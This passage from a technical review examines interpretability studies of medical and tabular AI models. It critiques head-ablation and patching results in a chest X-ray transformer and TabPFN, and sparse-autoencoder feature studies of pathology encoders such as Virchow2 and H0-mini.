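Another weakness is that the two additional heads qualified because their attention was concentrated, not because it fell on the corner. Neither put more than about 0.09 of its attention on any one square. Removing random heads from the same layers would also be a useful comparison, because removing any head may typically change 5% of diagnoses.

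### Why more training did not suppress the corner head

The researchers also trained the original model further on X-rays, in two ways, to see whether the head would stop attending to the corner.

| Training | Images affected | Average ratio over all images | Affected images that stayed affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 35.6 | |
| Last two layers, 5 epochs | 61.0% | 34.8 | 99.2% |
| All layers, 15 epochs | 62.5% | 29.2 | 98.4% |

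The first attempt could not have worked because the training changed only the last two of 12 layers, and attention in layer 8 depends only on that layer and the ones before it. The ratio should have stayed exactly the same, so the small change must have another cause, such as a difference in how the software processed the images.

Training all the layers failed to change the head. Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that this is because the text helps to predict the disease, so training rewards the model for attending to it. They suggest that training may even strengthen this tendency, but the number of affected images rose by only two out of 200, and the average ratio fell.

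A simpler explanation is that the model had little opportunity to change. It saw only 200 training images, and the learning rate was lower in earlier layers, with layer 8 trained at about half the rate of the last layer. If the classifier didn't depend on the text, there would also have been no reason for the head to change during training. Muhumuza and Kalenzi acknowledge that 200 images are few and propose training one model on images with text and another on the same number without it, which would be a much better test.

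### Two equally concentrated heads in TabPFN

In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared heads in TabPFN-2.5 that had equally concentrated attention. TabPFN-2.5 is a transformer that takes table rows with known answers and predicts the answer for a new row without further training. The version they tested has 18 layers, each with three heads that compare the table's columns.

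Their first table had three columns of random numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the answer was $ab + c$. They removed one head from one layer at a time and recorded the change in standard deviations. Entropy here runs from 0 for attention on a single place to 1 for perfectly even attention.

| Head | Entropy in the first layer | Largest effect of removing it | Layer with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
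| 0 | 0.22 | 0.015 | 14th |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.016 | 13th |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.076 | 1st |

In the first layer, heads 0 and 2 were equally selective, but only removing head 2 made much difference. The effect was nearly the same with 64 test rows as with 512. On a second table, where the answer was the square of the sum of 50 columns, the two first-layer heads again had similar entropies (0.22 and 0.24), and again only removing head 2 had a large effect.

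This shows that concentrated attention isn't enough to make a head important. Entropy measures how narrowly a head attends, not where, so the result doesn't show that two heads can attend to the same thing and differ in importance. Head 0 may have concentrated on a column that didn't matter. Gupta and colleagues plan to look at the weights themselves next.

The choice of test also changed the ranking of the heads. In addition to removing heads, Gupta and colleagues ran the first table with shifted inputs and then restored one head's original output. With this method, called patching, the three heads appeared to matter about equally, with largest effects of 0.228, 0.196 and 0.228 standard deviations. Head 2's largest effect was in the seventh layer instead of the first.

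Gupta and colleagues also restored the complete internal state after each layer, which brought back almost 100% of the original prediction every time. The later layers receive only that state, so restoring all of it has to restore the prediction, however the information is distributed. The result therefore doesn't support their interpretation that the information is widely distributed. The same experiment would be equally uninformative in a pathology encoder.

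### How far the results apply to pathology

The chest X-ray model is the most similar to a patch encoder, because many patch encoders are vision transformers too and their head maps also show the class token's attention. But chest X-rays have a fixed layout, with the lungs in the middle and the text in a corner, so a head can find the text partly by its position. Tumour can appear anywhere in a tissue patch, so a head has to detect it by its appearance.

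TabPFN has only three heads per layer for comparing columns, while a typical patch encoder has 12 or more. With more heads, others are more likely to carry the same information, so removing one head from a pathology encoder may have less effect than removing head 2 did in TabPFN. Geneformer's scores are even harder to apply to pathology encoders because they measure how well attention matches an experiment, not how often the model predicts correctly.

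None of the three models has a slide aggregator, and an aggregator could make a head's effect larger or smaller. Switching off an encoder head changes the vector of every patch on the slide. Suppose this changes the classifier scores of 10,000 patches by random amounts with an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 1. If the aggregator weights all patches equally and the random parts are independent, the slide's score shifts by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.01. A head could therefore matter for the slide even if its effect is hard to see in single patches, or matter very little if its effects on patches are large but inconsistent.

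The methodological lessons apply more widely. Researchers should measure an output that comes after all the heads they remove, and check that a model's diagnosis depends on ink before looking for the head that detects ink.

### Features instead of heads

A head may also be the wrong unit to study, since one head can do several things and several heads can share one task. Researchers can instead look for separate features in the patch vector, regardless of which heads produced them.

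The numbers in a patch vector are hard to interpret one by one. *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders* (Le, Shen and colleagues, 2024) examined PLUTO, a patch encoder from the company PathAI that describes each patch with 384 numbers. One of these numbers mixed at least three properties, since it was higher for large cells, for purple backgrounds and for cells that weren't elongated.

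A sparse autoencoder rewrites such a vector as a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero for any given patch. In its basic form, it computes the list $h$ from the patch vector $z$ and then tries to rebuild the vector as $\hat z$:

$$h = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(z - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat z = W_d h + b_d$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and the matrices $W$ and vectors $b$ are learned. Training minimises

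$$L = \lVert \hat z - z \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i h_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises using many or large features. Ideally, each number in $h$ will then stand for one recognisable thing.

Le and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 3,072 features on 1.1 million patches and compared the features with cell counts from another PathAI program. One feature correlated at 0.7 with the number of plasma cells, a type of immune cell, and at less than 0.1 with the other cell types. The best of the original 384 numbers correlated at only 0.29 with plasma cells and also rose with other immune cells. Such a large difference is unlikely to come only from having more features to choose from, though that does make a good match more likely.

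The results were much weaker for tumour and stroma, the two tissues that head maps are supposed to separate. The best correlation between a feature and a cell count was 0.37 for cancer cells and 0.21 for fibroblasts, the cells that make the fibres of the stroma. Errors in the automatic counts may have lowered these figures, and a feature could represent stroma without following the number of fibroblasts. Still, a sparse autoencoder doesn't automatically produce a clean feature for each tissue.

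### Switching features off

A feature's correlation with cell counts, like a head's overlap score, doesn't show whether a prediction uses it. Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues tested this directly in a June 2026 preprint, *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on more than 120 million patch vectors from the encoder Virchow2. The autoencoder describes each patch with at most 30 active features out of roughly 10,000 that appear regularly. Classifiers gave almost the same predictions on vectors rebuilt from these features as on the originals.

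Researchers took 1,000 images in which a model had detected breast cancer in a lymph node. They used integrated gradients to rank the model's features by importance to the prediction, then switched them off one after another. Switching off the top five changed more than 80% of the predictions from tumour to normal. The most important feature seemed to represent large cancer cells in cords and sheets.

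This is the closest thing to a removal test of a "tumour unit" in a pathology encoder. As with Huang's heads, the researchers chose the features for their effect on the prediction, so a large effect is unsurprising. They compared it with switching features off in random order, but if they drew from all 10,000, five random features would nearly always be off already. A stricter comparison would draw only from features active in the same image.

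The second most important feature responded to a mixture of cancer cells and lymphocytes, so a single feature can still combine cell types that a pathologist would want to test separately.

Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, removed features to predict whether prostate cancer would return within five years without relying on which scanner had produced the image. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 3,840 features on vectors from the encoder H0-mini, then trained a classifier to tell two scanners apart. They set the features that pointed most strongly to the second scanner to zero and trained a relapse classifier on the remaining features, using only images from the first scanner. The table gives the AUC in percent.

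| Input to the relapse classifier | The two scanners | Four new sets of images |
|---|---|---|
| Original patch vectors | 68.4 | 61.4 |
| All sparse features | 69.3 | 60.9 |
| 256 scanner features removed | 69.6 | 61.0 |
| 3,500 scanner features removed | 69.2 | 62.2 |

The gains are small and uneven. On one of the four new sets, all three versions with sparse features did worse than the original vectors. More surprisingly, the classifier did so well after losing 91% of its features. The remaining 340 must contain the information about relapse, but the full classifier may still have used the other 3,500, because Witte and colleagues trained a new classifier after each removal. Removing 3,500 random features instead would show whether the gain on new images came from removing scanner information or just from having fewer features.

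The paper does report a comparison with removing random features for another measure, which shows whether images with the same outcome lie closer together than images from the same scanner. Removing scanner features consistently improved this measure, while removing random features made little difference until 1,024 were gone. The chosen features therefore seem to carry information about the scanner.

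Results are mixed on whether researchers can change a single feature without side effects. When Kim and colleagues increased a "lymphocyte" feature and used an image generator to turn the changed vectors back into pictures, the pictures showed more and more lymphocytes. In a similar experiment in *SCALE* with the encoder UNI2-h, changing a single feature often altered other aspects of the tissue or damaged the image. Moving the whole list of features towards a typical example of the target tissue worked better. The image generator may have caused some of the damage, since it had to draw from an unusual vector.

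Researchers could also study heads and sparse features together by switching off a suspected stroma head, recomputing the patch vectors and seeing which features change. If activations of stroma features fall much more than when other heads in the layer are switched off, the head helps to pass on information about stroma. If activations of nuclei features fall instead, the head's attention map has been misleading.
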